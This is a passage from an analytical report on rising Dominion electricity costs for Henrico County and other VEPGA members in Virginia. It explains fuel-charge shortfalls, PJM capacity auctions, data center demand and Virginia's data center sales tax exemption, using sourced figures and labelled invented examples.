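That is 12% to 13% of the $538 million that members were paying before July 2026, but only about 10% of the $672 million they pay now. The 12% therefore fits the dollar figures only if it is a share of the old bills. Added to the first increase, it makes a two-year total of about 37%. Under the usual reading, 12% on top of the new bills, the total would be 40%. Members would then have to pay about $81 million more in 2027, which is at least $12 million above the costs Burr and Lord list.

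For Henrico, the dollar figures imply a bill of about $27.5 million from July 2027, rather than $28 million. The $500,000 difference is small compared with the costs VEPGA left out of its minimum.

One of those is a new rider for the carbon market RGGI, which Virginia rejoined in the summer of 2026. Dominion expects to spend almost $1.18 billion on allowances through February 2028, according to *Dominion asks SCC to recoup RGGI costs from customers* (Heckt, 2026). Dominion plans to start charging customers for them in March 2027, and the SCC has until February 5 to decide how. The average household would pay about $13 more a month, or about $10 if Dominion spreads the costs from the first eight months over two years. Environmental groups told the SCC that spreading them out would add as much as $17 million in financing costs.

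The state will return 45% of its RGGI revenue to homes, small businesses and churches through a bill credit, which officials expect to offset almost all of the rider's cost to them. Heckt does not list local governments among the recipients. Unless they are added, Henrico's taxpayers could get a credit on their home bills and still pay the full rider for their schools.

Neither Heckt nor Burr and Lord give the amount that local governments would pay. If an average household uses 1,000 kWh a month, $10 is one cent per kWh. At that rate, the hypothetical office that uses 10,000 kWh would pay another $100 a month, adding 8% to its new bill of $1,250. Burr and Lord expect the rider to raise members' rates in the contract year that begins in July 2027. If the rider starts in March for local governments too, Henrico will also have to pay for four months of it from the current budget.

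Dominion's proposed $67 billion merger with NextEra, another large power company, needs the SCC's approval and could raise or lower bills. If the SCC approves a credit or a rate increase for jurisdictional customers as part of the merger, VEPGA's members will receive the same treatment.

The base rate is more certain because the contract sets it through June 30, 2028. A higher base rate for jurisdictional customers in January 2028 would not immediately change what Henrico pays. The postponed fuel costs are temporary, so bills should fall somewhat once members have repaid them, unless new costs replace them.

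Fuel costs are the main uncertainty. The amount members repay from July 2027 can grow with Dominion's actual fuel spending, and the regular fuel charge can also rise. Members now pay about $187 million a year for fuel, so a further 10% rise would add about $19 million, or nearly 3% of their total bills. Cheaper fuel could bring the increase below 12%, although Burr and Lord call that figure a minimum.

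## Why the fuel charge nearly doubled

The new contract raises what VEPGA's members pay Dominion for fuel by about 97%, from $95 million a year to $187 million. If Dominion had also collected the $54 million it postponed, the charge would have been about two and a half times its old level.

Fuel prices did not have to double for that to happen, because the charge also includes repayment of the previous year's shortfall.

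### How a forecast turns into a shortfall

Under the Code of Virginia's *Recovery of fuel and purchased power costs* (2026), an electric utility gives the SCC an estimate of its fuel costs for the next 12 months. The SCC examines the estimate and orders a charge to recover the costs it considers appropriate. VEPGA's members instead have a contract and their own running balance with Dominion, but their fuel charge is calculated the same way. Customers pay the forecast price all year, regardless of what Dominion actually spends.

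Suppose a small utility expects to sell 100 million kWh in a year and spend $3 million on fuel, so it charges 3 cents per kWh for fuel. Then a very cold January raises the price of gas, and the utility spends $600,000 more on fuel that month than the charge brings in. The charge stays the same until the utility next sets it. The utility then adds the $600,000 shortfall and raises its fuel cost forecast by $300,000, because it now expects gas to cost more.

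| Invented utility | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast fuel cost | $3.0 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Repayment of the shortfall | none | $0.6 million | none |
| Fuel charge per kWh | 3.0 cents | 3.9 cents | 3.3 cents |

The cold month raises the second year's charge through both the repayment and the higher forecast. The charge goes up 30%, although the utility expects its fuel to cost only 10% more. The charge falls in the third year if the new forecast is right. If the forecast is too low again, another repayment replaces the first.

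### Gas prices, a cold January and the war in Iran

Dominion's fuel costs closely follow the price of natural gas. According to Burr and Lord, nearly every forecaster in January 2025 expected that price to stay about level that year and rise slightly in 2026. It rose more than expected in 2025 and spiked in January 2026 because of abnormally cold weather. The war in Iran then raised energy prices, including the price of gas. Burr and Lord give no gas prices, so their account doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

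In January, Dominion requested $105.7 million, based on a forecast of the shortfall from early that month. By May, the amount needed had risen to $146 million. About $40 million of that, or 28%, arose after the January request, mainly because of the cold. The other 72% came from events in 2025 and what Dominion expected for the year ahead.

The war began on February 28, according to Newsweek, about a month after VEPGA received the request. The war therefore cannot have caused the $105.7 million, and it can have caused only part of the $40 million that came later. The similar shortfall in household fuel costs built up from July 2025 to June 2026, and the war overlapped with only the last four months of that period, although Bacon's Rebellion blamed the war for the surge. The war could have a larger effect on what VEPGA's members owe from July 2027.

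The cold is easier to connect to the bill. In a freeze, people use more electricity for heating, while homes and businesses that heat with gas compete with power plants for it. Dominion then has to generate or buy more electricity when each unit costs the most. WVTF, a Virginia public radio station, reported in *Dominion ratepayers on the hook again as give turns into take* (2026) that Dominion told the SCC it could not have planned for the historic demand during January's Winter Storm Fern.

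That defense is reasonable for one storm but weaker for Dominion's whole record. The local news site WYDaily (2025) reported that Dominion also cited a cold January when it asked for a higher household fuel charge in the spring of 2025. Grayson Holmes, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told the SCC that Dominion had underestimated its fuel costs by $1 billion or more in three of the past five years. Dominion has also erred in the other direction, since part of the 2025 request came from the end of a $3.99 monthly fuel credit, which presumably returned money it had over-collected. But the recent errors have been large, and bad weather is not the only explanation.

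### The electricity Dominion buys from others

The fuel charge also covers electricity that Dominion buys from other producers, mostly through PJM's market. Its combined spending on fuel and purchased power rose from about $1.7 billion in 2020 to $4.4 billion in 2025, an increase of 152%. SCC staff gave those figures, which appear in Royal Examiner's *Dominion Asks SCC to Recover an Additional $922 Million for Fuel Costs*. (Holmes gave WVTF the same $4.4 billion for the 12 months ending in June 2026, against a forecast of $3.5 billion.)

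Dominion imported 20% of its electricity in 2020 and 40% in 2024, according to Saller, a retired systems engineer writing for a local news site. He bases his argument on Dominion's own long-term plan. In 2021 Dominion expected demand to grow by 1% a year, but by 2023 it expected 6% because of data centers. To keep up, it would have had to add more than one generator the size of those at the Lake Anna nuclear plant every year. It bought electricity instead, at a higher price per kilowatt-hour than before.

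Buying a larger share of its electricity raises a utility's average cost even if no price changes. Suppose a utility spends 2 cents on fuel for each kWh it generates and pays 5 cents for each kWh it buys. If it buys 20% of its supply, the average is 2.6 cents. If demand grows until it buys 40%, the average is 3.2 cents, or 23% more. All customers pay the average, including a school that uses no more electricity than before.

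A cold month also raises costs more for a utility that buys a larger share of its electricity. If the market price doubles to 10 cents, the average cost rises by 1 cent for the utility that buys 20% and by 2 cents for the one that buys 40%. Data centers therefore add to the cost of a winter storm when they push demand beyond what a utility's own power plants can supply.

Carol Myers, who works on utility accounting for the SCC, testified that Dominion's forecasts of purchased power "did not fully capture these changing dynamics", and that this contributed significantly to the recent shortfalls. According to WVTF's summary, she thought Dominion had failed to account for rapidly rising electricity use, especially in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley". Holmes, who was working for an environmental group, thought a "good chunk" of the problem was data center demand growing faster than Dominion's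 supply, but he also blamed volatile gas prices and extreme weather.

Dominion attributed its July increase for households to fuel costs and the need to purchase power, according to Clean Virginia's *New Dominion Rate Hikes Underscore Need for Reforms to Protect Virginia Families* (2026). Clean Virginia, which campaigns for stricter utility regulation, complained that this explanation left out data centers. In the SCC case, Dominion witness K. Scott Gaskill argued that the company's best protection against PJM's prices was the generation it owns or has under contract. He also suggested that returning to the RGGI carbon market would make Dominion buy more power. That may prove true, but Virginia rejoined only in the summer of 2026, too late to have caused the shortfall.

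It is still unclear how much of the extra spending came from buying more electricity and how much from higher prices. Myers asked the SCC to make Dominion analyze both in its next fuel case, and a Dominion executive said the company was willing.

VEPGA's members pay for capacity in their base rates, as households do, so its rising price is not part of the near-doubling of the fuel charge. In 2025 Dominion asked to move capacity costs into households' fuel charge, but the SCC refused, Cardinal News reported.

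### How households are paying for the same winter

Households owed Dominion for the same expensive year, but their fuel charge rose by only 27% in July 2026. The table shows the charge for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month, the usual figure for a typical home. The earliest figure comes from Haner's *PJM Capacity Auction Costs Coming to Your Dominion Bill*, and the rest come from Bacon's Rebellion, the blog he writes for.

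| Household fuel charge | Per month |
|---|---|
| From July 2024 | $20.74 |
| From July 2025 | $29.68 |
| From July 2026 | $37.65 |
| From July 2026, if Dominion had collected the whole shortfall in a year | $51.47 |

Collecting the full amount at once would have added $21.79 a month. Nearly $14 of that was for the past year's shortfall, and most of the remaining $8 was for higher expected costs. Dominion asked to collect only the $8 through the fuel charge and to borrow the rest.

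That request needed new legislation. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-585.1:2* (2026) gave Dominion until July 15 to apply and the SCC four months to decide. The SCC approved the plan on September 29. It allowed Dominion to recover $2.691 billion in projected fuel costs and about $65.8 million left over from 2024–25 through the regular charge, according to Paullin (2026), in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization*. (The $2.691 billion presumably covers only jurisdictional customers, since it is far less than the $4.4 billion that Dominion had been spending.)

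The SCC also let Dominion issue bonds for the $922.1 million shortfall, less than the $1.2 billion that Burr and Lord had mentioned in July. Investors will give Dominion the money up front, and customers will repay them with interest over seven years. IEEFA's *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) points out that even new customers can't avoid the charge. A data center that opens in 2028 will therefore help pay for the fuel that Dominion burned in January 2026.

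Dominion estimated the bond charge at $1.80 a month for a typical home. Saller reports that customers will start paying it in January, but gives the charge as $2 and mistakenly gives the term as 30 years. The bond charge and July's $8 increase together add almost $10 a month, about 6% of a typical Henrico household's bill at the start of 2026. Paying the whole shortfall in one year would have added almost 13%. Households also pay about $2.90 a month for bonds that cover the 2022–23 shortfall, and will for about four more years.

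WVTF, citing SCC calculations, put the total cost to a household at $258 over seven years, compared with $252 if Dominion had collected everything in one year. Both totals seem to include the first year's $8 increase as well as the shortfall, because 84 monthly payments of $1.80 come to only $151. The $6 difference is small for seven years of interest. One likely reason is that growing electricity sales will spread the debt across more customers.

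IEEFA, a research institute that favors a faster move away from fossil fuels, argues that the bonds hide the real cost of relying on gas. Myers called this kind of borrowing "untenable" as a regular practice. The second set of payments will begin years before the first ends, so another bad winter could leave households paying for three shortfalls at once.

VEPGA's members avoid this by repaying their shortfalls sooner. They opposed the bonds in 2023 too, when a Dominion Energy executive testified that VEPGA was the only party that expressly opposed them. Henrico's schools should finish paying for the fuel costs of the January cold by the middle of 2028, without interest, while Henrico families will pay until about the end of 2033.

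Faster repayment does not fully explain why the members' charge rose so much more than the household charge. Without bonds or postponement, the household charge would have risen 73% and VEPGA's more than 150%. VEPGA's members may have started from a lower price. The household charge had already risen 43% in July 2025, while Burr and Lord mention only a change in base rates for VEPGA that month. If the members' fuel charge did not change then, they took two years of increases at once. Without the bonds, the household charge would also have risen about 150% from its July 2024 level, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

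Both groups bear the risk of a wrong forecast. Dominion can pass up to 100% of its fuel costs to customers, so it has less reason to guard against a price spike than a company spending its own money. State delegate Irene Shin called this a "moral hazard" in testimony in the household case. A 2026 Virginia law requires the SCC to examine how well Dominion limits this risk, starting with the next annual fuel case. The SCC must consider hedging, which can fix some prices in advance, and cost-sharing, which would make the utility pay part of an overrun.

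Better fuel purchasing by Dominion would also help Henrico, because VEPGA's members pay what the fuel actually costs. Cost-sharing might not help the county. If the SCC made Dominion absorb part of a future overrun for customers whose rates the SCC sets, VEPGA would probably have to negotiate the same protection for its members.

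## How data center demand raises the price of capacity

Fuel accounts for most of Henrico's increase, but data centers affect the price of capacity more directly than the price of fuel. Capacity is the commitment of power plants to be available when demand is highest, and PJM buys most of the region's capacity at auction. The price rose more than elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $329.17 for the year that began in June 2026.

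### How the auction sets the price

Each auction covers one delivery year, from June to the following May. PJM normally holds it about three years ahead so that companies have time to build new plants. Recent auctions have run late. PJM held the 2028/29 auction in July 2026, only about 23 months before the delivery year starts.

PJM first forecasts the year's highest demand. For 2028/29 it expected a peak of 165,954 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). It then adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, currently 20%, bringing the total to about 199,000 MW of power plants. With that reserve, PJM expects to run short on only one day in ten years.

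Some plants fail when they are needed most, so PJM credits each type of plant only with the output it expects at the riskiest times. The plant type PJM uses as a reference gets credit for about 79 MW of every 100 MW. These deductions reduce the 199,000 MW to a reliability requirement of 156,013 MW.

Owners of power plants then offer their capacity at the lowest price they would accept. Companies that pay customers to cut demand in an emergency can make offers too. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and compares the total with a demand curve, which shows the price it will pay for each amount of capacity. That price is high when supply is below the requirement and falls as the reserve grows. The price at which the offers meet the curve is the clearing price. Every accepted seller receives it, including those who offered their capacity for much less.

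Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap and floor have overridden the curve. They resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. For 2028/29, the cap was $325 per megawatt per day and the floor was $175. Both will apply to one more auction, for 2029/30.

### Why a few gigawatts can raise the price for everyone

Suppose a region has 100 GW of capacity on offer. The owners of 95 GW would accept $50 per megawatt per day or less, the owners of 3 GW of older plants want $100, and the owners of the last 2 GW want $270. In this simplified example, the region needs a fixed amount of capacity, and the price rises to a cap of $325 if the region cannot buy enough.

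| Capacity the region needs | Capacity it can buy | Clearing price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 GW | 97 GW | $100 | $9.7 million |
| 100 GW | 100 GW | $270 | $27 million |
| 102 GW | 100 GW | $325 | $32.5 million |

If new data centers raise demand by 3%, from 97 GW to 100 GW, the cost almost triples. The data centers pay $810,000 a day for their 3 GW. Everyone else pays $16.5 million more a day for the same 97 GW as before. A school system that needs 1 MW would pay $98,550 a year instead of $36,500, without using any more electricity.

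A loss of supply can also raise the price. The price would rise to the same $270 if demand stayed at 97 GW and 3 GW of the cheapest plants closed.

### The auctions since 2024

| Delivery year | Regional price per MW per day | Price in Dominion's zone | Shortfall against the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | outside the auction | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $444.26 | none |
| **2026/27 (in force on July 1, 2026)** | $329.17 (cap) | same | none |
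| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | same | 6,623 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | same | 6,831 MW |

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the regional prices. The 2027/28 shortfall is the one PJM (2025) originally announced, which it later lowered to about 6,517 MW.

Before 2025/26, Dominion's zone met its capacity requirement outside the auction, an option PJM gives to utilities that can arrange their own supply. When the zone joined the auction, its price was $444.26, well above the regional price. PJM sets a separate price for a zone when the grid cannot bring in enough cheaper capacity from elsewhere. Clean Power Press (2026) lists the $444.26 under 2026/27, but prices in every zone were capped at $329.17 that year, so the figure must be for 2025/26.

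In June 2026, the auction price in Dominion's zone fell by 26%, while the price in most of the region rose by 22%. The new auction price did not cause the increase in Henrico's rate a month later, although Dominion may still have been recovering costs from the jump a year earlier.

In the auction for 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 10,864 MW. That left the region with a reserve of 14.7%, below the target of 20%. The whole region had first fallen short the year before, in 2027/28. PJM (2026) cautioned that a shortfall does not necessarily mean blackouts, but it does mean smaller reserves and more risk.

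PJM also calculated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and total charges would have been $13.3 billion higher. The auction would have secured only 77 MW more, because PJM had already accepted nearly everything on offer. The cap therefore saved customers a lot of money with little immediate effect on reliability. Its effect on later years is less certain. PJM does not know what owners would have offered without a cap, and it acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment.

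David Mills, PJM's chief executive, said the auction results showed demand growing faster than supply. The peak forecast had risen by 1,375 MW since the previous auction, largely because of data centers and other large loads, while new plants and upgrades added only 525 MW of capacity.

*Power grid auction falls short of meeting 2028-29 energy needs* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Dominion also pointed to the retirement of fossil-fuel plants and other constraints on the system. PJM's figures support this, particularly for earlier years. Before deductions for reliability, generating capacity in its region fell from about 198,700 MW for 2021/22 to 186,100 MW for 2025/26, then recovered to 193,400 MW. Retirements therefore used up much of the region's spare capacity, but they do not explain why the shortfall appeared while supply was growing again. PJM also reported that delayed transmission upgrades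 had significantly affected how much capacity Dominion's zone could import.

High prices should attract new plants, but builders need more time than the late auctions give them. PJM acknowledged that plants would still need time for permits and construction even if grid connections were approved faster. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, investors are also wary because nobody knows how fast data centers will grow and PJM is considering major changes to the market. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission likewise blames rapid demand growth, plant retirements and slow construction.

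### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without their load in the demand forecast. It attributes the difference between that amount and the actual charges to data centers.

| Delivery year | Data center load in the forecast | Total charges | Attributed to data centers | Share |
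|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of the charges over the four auctions to data centers, or 46% of the total. The loads and the newest estimate come from its July presentation, *Market Monitor Report* (2026), and the earlier estimates come from its annual report (2026).

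Data center load in the forecast nearly tripled, yet the charges attributed to it fell by a third, partly because of the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand worsens the shortage but cannot raise the price. Without the cap, the 2028/29 charges would have been $29.7 billion, and the amount attributed to data centers would probably have been much larger.

The other reason is that the auctions would have become more expensive even without data centers. Subtracting the monitor's estimates of what data centers added leaves a cost of about $5.4 billion for 2025/26 and $10.1 billion for 2028/29. Part of that rise could come from the price floor, if the monitor kept it in the reruns. At the floor price of $175, buying as much capacity as PJM did for 2028/29 would cost about $8.8 billion.

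Most of the estimated cost comes from data centers that did not yet exist. For 2027/28, forecasts of future data centers raised the charges by 61%, while existing data centers raised them by only 4%, according to a summary of the monitor's analysis in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). PJM bases its forecast partly on utilities' estimates, which RTO Insider called "very imprecise". The consultancy Charles River Associates noted that PJM lowered its forecast for 2027/28 after the auction, but the $333.44 price stayed the same. If some of the data centers are never built, their forecast demand will still have raised the price other customers paid.

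In 2024 the monitor published an earlier set of reruns, which tested changes to the auction rules rather than data center demand. PJM (2024) objected that the monitor had ignored some of its own recommendations, and that a different way of modeling risk and crediting plants would have sent the price to the maximum across the whole region. A rerun's results depend on which conditions the analyst changes. To estimate the effect of data centers, the monitor has to assume that the supply of power plants would have been the same without them. If lower prices had led owners to close more plants, the real effect of data centers would have been smaller than the estimate.

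The largest jump in price also came in the year that PJM changed how it credits power plants. Offers from plants and from customers who would cut demand fell from about 148,900 MW for 2024/25 to 135,700 MW for 2025/26, even though Dominion's zone had joined the auction. PJM attributes part of the decrease to the new method.

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) blames higher bills mainly on the design of the auction and on the way PJM models supply and demand. The paper was written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power plants and data centers. It rebuilds PJM's main model and estimates that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion from 2025 to 2027.

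Their explanation and the monitor's can both be right. In the invented auction above, 3 GW of new demand and the loss of 3 GW of supply each raised the price from $100 to $270, and undercounting the supply by 3 GW would do the same. When several of these happen together, removing any one of them could bring the price back down. The $12 billion and the $29.4 billion may therefore include some of the same money, so adding them could count it twice. The monitor accepts that supply would eventually have become tight without data centers, though slowly enough to give the market more time to respond.

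The monitor's estimate leaves out some of the costs that data centers add, because it covers only capacity. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, said data centers also raise the cost of energy and transmission.

### From the auction price to Henrico's bill

The first big increase reached the wholesale market in June 2025. The average cost of capacity rose from $4.16 per megawatt-hour in May to $18.12 in June, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (January 2026). In the first half of 2026, capacity made up $19.61 of the total wholesale price of $114.50. The monitor attributed $11.11 of that total, or a little over one cent per kWh, to data centers' effect on capacity prices. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the figure for January through July was $10.48, or 9%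 of the total.

These are averages for the whole region, and Henrico doesn't pay them directly. Dominion has to buy capacity for its customers, but it also owns power plants that earn capacity payments, so a higher price raises both its costs and its revenue. PJM says the $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay because it includes capacity that utilities supply to themselves or have already bought under other contracts.

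Suppose a utility's customers need 20,000 MW of capacity and its own plants provide 17,000 MW. If it passes all of the plants' capacity revenue on to its customers, they pay the auction price only for the other 3,000 MW.

| Invented utility | Price per MW per day | Capacity it lacks | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $30 | 3,000 MW | $33 million |
| After the price rises | $330 | 3,000 MW | $361 million |
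| After data centers also add 2,000 MW | $330 | 5,000 MW | $602 million |

The higher price costs this utility's customers $328 million a year, on top of what they pay for its plants through the base rate. If the utility owned no plants, the higher price would cost them $2.19 billion. A data center anywhere in PJM can raise the price, but one in the utility's own territory also increases the amount the utility has to buy (last row), unless the utility adds capacity to match. Dominion faces both problems, and Burr and Lord describe the capacity shortage in its zone as especially severe.

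The price affects customers without such protection much more. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that the monthly capacity charge for an industrial customer using 10 MW would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported.

Burr and Lord list only one capacity cost separately for VEPGA's members, which is $12 million a year starting in July 2027. Henrico's share would be about $450,000 if the cost is split in the same proportions as the members' total bills. The $42 million base rate increase that began in July 2026 may also include some capacity costs, but Burr and Lord don't break it down. Because the contract fixes the base rate, a change in the auction price should not affect what Henrico pays for capacity before July 2028.

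### PJM's plans for new large loads

PJM's main proposals are to buy more capacity for the region and to limit how much power new data centers can draw from the grid during a shortage. Its board put forward both in July 2026, according to Howland's *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (2026). Both need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets.

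The extra capacity would come from a one-time "backstop" auction. PJM's staff had suggested buying about 6.8 GW, the size of the latest shortfall. The limits on data centers are part of a plan called Connect and Manage, which would let large new customers connect to the grid provided they operate flexibly when necessary, so that a shortage disrupts other customers less. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) also lists changes to grid connections, the wider market and PJM's own governance.

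PJM has already taken some smaller steps. It created a temporary fast track to connect up to ten large, state-sponsored generation projects. In June it began matching data centers and other large customers with developers of new supply, for contracts that often last ten years or more.

The backstop auction soon raised concerns about who should pay. PJM told FERC that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). States would also have to make sure any benefits reached people's electric bills (Hafner, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps*). PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. But FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about cost allocation, and PJM delayed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair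 slams PJM ‘mess’*).

The market monitor wants a more complete separation. In Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026), the preferred option is for new data centers to bring their own new generation. PJM would hold a separate auction for those that do not, and Bowring proposes 15-year contracts for the capacity they buy there. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring argued that they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

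In the invented auction, the monitor's plan would keep the price for everyone else at $100 if the data centers' 3 GW came from new plants. If data centers could sign contracts with existing plants instead, those plants would no longer be available to other customers, and the price would rise anyway. The plan therefore depends on companies building new supply, which they have been slow to do even at record prices.

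PJM scheduled its next regular auction, covering 2029/30, for December 2026. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They warned that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The 2029/30 price would take effect in June 2029, 11 months after Henrico's current contract with Dominion ends.

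## Virginia's data centers and the grid being built for them

Dominion supplies power to most of the world's largest data center market. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, wrote to PJM in January that Virginia's market was larger than the next five U.S. markets combined. Data centers drew 4 GW from Dominion's grid when demand peaked in 2025, and Dominion expects them to draw 16.6 GW by 2046. Dominion relies heavily on that forecast to justify new power plants and lines, so Henrico's future rates depend partly on whether the forecast is right.

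### How many there are, and how much power they use

Published counts of Virginia's data centers range from "more than 300" in The Richmonder's *Henrico became a data center hub seemingly overnight*, apparently from 2025, to 451 in operation, according to SWVA Today. Ferreira's figure is "400-plus." Some of the difference is growth, but neither The Richmonder nor SWVA Today defines a data center, and the term can mean one building or a whole campus. In Henrico, the storage company Iron Mountain bought 66 acres for four data center buildings, which could be counted as one data center or as four.

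The number of companies is much lower. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) uses reports that 62 operators filed for fiscal year 2025, and Blackwell's forecast covers only about 52 Dominion customers.

Counts of Henrico's data centers have the same problem. Axios reported 16 in May 2024, The Richmonder later repeated that number, and Gault found 37 in June 2026. The county has certainly gained some since 2024, but part of the increase could come from counting buildings instead of sites. The 37 do not include the 17 planned data centers Gault also reported.

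Electricity use is a better measure than the number of data centers because the grid has to supply the power, however many buildings use it. The 451 data centers SWVA Today reported use 3,583 MW, an average of about 8 MW each. The total is close to Blackwell's 4 GW, although his figure covers only Dominion's customers, at the hour when demand across the whole system peaked.

Comparisons with homes are less reliable. SWVA Today equates 3,583 MW with nearly 896,000 homes, or 4 kW per home. Axios' *Richmond is suddenly America's hottest data center hub* equates 720 MW with more than 500,000 homes, or about 1.4 kW per home. The lower figure matches the average draw of a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month. At that rate, the state's data centers use about as much electricity as 2.5 million homes.

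Dominion's load reached a record 24,678 MW on January 23, 2025, according to JoJack (2026) in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*. Data centers' 4 GW was about 16% of that. Their share of annual electricity use must be higher, because they run day and night while demand from homes and offices falls after a peak. For example, if data centers averaged 90% of their peak load and the whole system averaged 60%, their share would be about 24%.

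It is harder to determine how much of this is for artificial intelligence. Blackwell divides the load by customer, not by what the computers do, and the same company may run email, video, cloud storage and AI models in one building. The industry was large before the AI boom. Data center demand in Dominion's territory grew about 20% a year for a decade, Utility Dive reported. At that rate, about 2.3 of the 4 GW already existed in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Operators typically replace their equipment about every five years, though, so some of that 2.3 GW may now power AI chips installed in older buildings.

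### What Dominion means by a contract

Dominion signs three agreements with a data center as a project advances, and its widely quoted contract totals include all of them.

| Agreement | What the customer commits to | Total in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | A $250,000 deposit for a study, with no obligation to build | 30.1 GW |
| Construction letter | Repaying Dominion's investments on its behalf if it cancels | 7.1 GW |
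| Electric service agreement | Terms, collateral and a contracted amount of capacity | 9.8 GW |
| All agreements | | 47.0 GW |

Almost two-thirds of the 47 GW was therefore for projects whose developers could still withdraw. The engineering study takes 9 to 12 months and gives the developer a cost estimate and a connection date. The developer then has 90 days to request a construction letter and another 90 to sign it. Dominion reserves capacity for the project only after the developer signs.

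By December 2025 the total was 48.5 GW, according to Utility Dive. On October 30, 2026, Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, put it at 54.9 GW, with over 12 GW under electric service agreements, as DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*, reported. JoJack's 70,000 MW is larger still because it counts requests. (Her "megawatts per day" should simply be megawatts.)

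Even with a signed service agreement, a data center may not use all of its capacity, because customers fill their buildings over several years and leave room for growth. The 4 GW peak in 2025 was about 41% of the 9.8 GW under service agreements.

Blackwell's forecast begins with meter readings going back to 2013. Dominion models its seven largest or fastest-growing customers separately and the others as a group, then adds the results of the models it selects to get a high estimate. A single model of the whole industry gives a low estimate, and the forecast is the average of the two. Growth from 4 GW to 16.6 GW by 2046 is about 7% a year, much slower than the past decade's 20%.

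Finally, Blackwell argues that the service agreements and construction letters, which total 16.9 GW, support the forecast through 2045. But this argument compares contracted capacity with actual demand, which Blackwell himself stresses are different. If data centers kept using 41% of their contracted capacity, 16.9 GW of contracts would produce only about 7 GW of demand. To reach the forecast 16.6 GW, data centers would have to use a much larger share of their contracted capacity or hold about 40 GW of firm contracts. Both are possible over 20 years, but the firm contracts of 2025 don't guarantee either.

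### Why so many chose Virginia

SWVA Today attributes Virginia's concentration of data centers to the state's telecommunications network, tax breaks, workforce and welcoming officials. The network came first. In the 1990s, Northern Virginia had one of the earliest exchanges where internet providers connected their networks, and fiber-optic cables followed. Data centers benefit from being close to those connections and to each other, so each new one made the area more attractive for others. About 80% of the state's data centers are in Northern Virginia, according to The Richmonder.

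Data center companies use so much electricity that it matters as much to them as fiber. When state economists modeled the industry for the Department of Taxation, they assumed that electricity made up 40% of its inputs.

The tax break began small in 2008, when Tommy Wright, a state delegate from rural southern Virginia, introduced a sales tax exemption to bring a data center to Mecklenburg County, according to Cardinal News. Legislators extended it to other places with high unemployment and expected it to cost the state up to $1.54 million. Microsoft chose Mecklenburg two years later, and its data centers now provide about a quarter of the county's budget.

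In 2009 Apple picked North Carolina for a $1 billion data center, which embarrassed Virginia's leaders. Two Henrico legislators, Senator Walter Stosch and Delegate John O'Bannon, responded with bills that extended the exemption to the whole state in 2010. The bills also lowered the number of jobs a company had to create and added cooling equipment and backup systems to the list of tax-free purchases. Officials estimated the cost at $2.8 million for fiscal year 2012 and warned that the cost in later years was unknown.

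Data center operators reported to the state that the exemption saved them $1.29 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025. The state comptroller's often-quoted figure of $1.6 billion may be lower than the operators' 2025 total because that total includes local and regional sales taxes.

The companies that reported had 9,395 employees in 2025, so the exemption was worth about $207,000 per employee that year. That figure leaves out construction workers and suppliers. A 2024 study by the legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), attributed 74,000 jobs in all to the industry.

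Whether Virginia loses money on the exemption depends on how many data centers would have come without it. The Department of Taxation estimates that two years of investment will bring in $5.3 billion of state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in sales tax the companies did not pay. The department uses JLARC's 2019 estimate that 90% of the investment depended on the exemption. The table applies the department's method to other assumptions.

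| Investment that would have come anyway | Net revenue with the exemption | Revenue without it | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the state's assumption) | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | gain of $1.3 billion |
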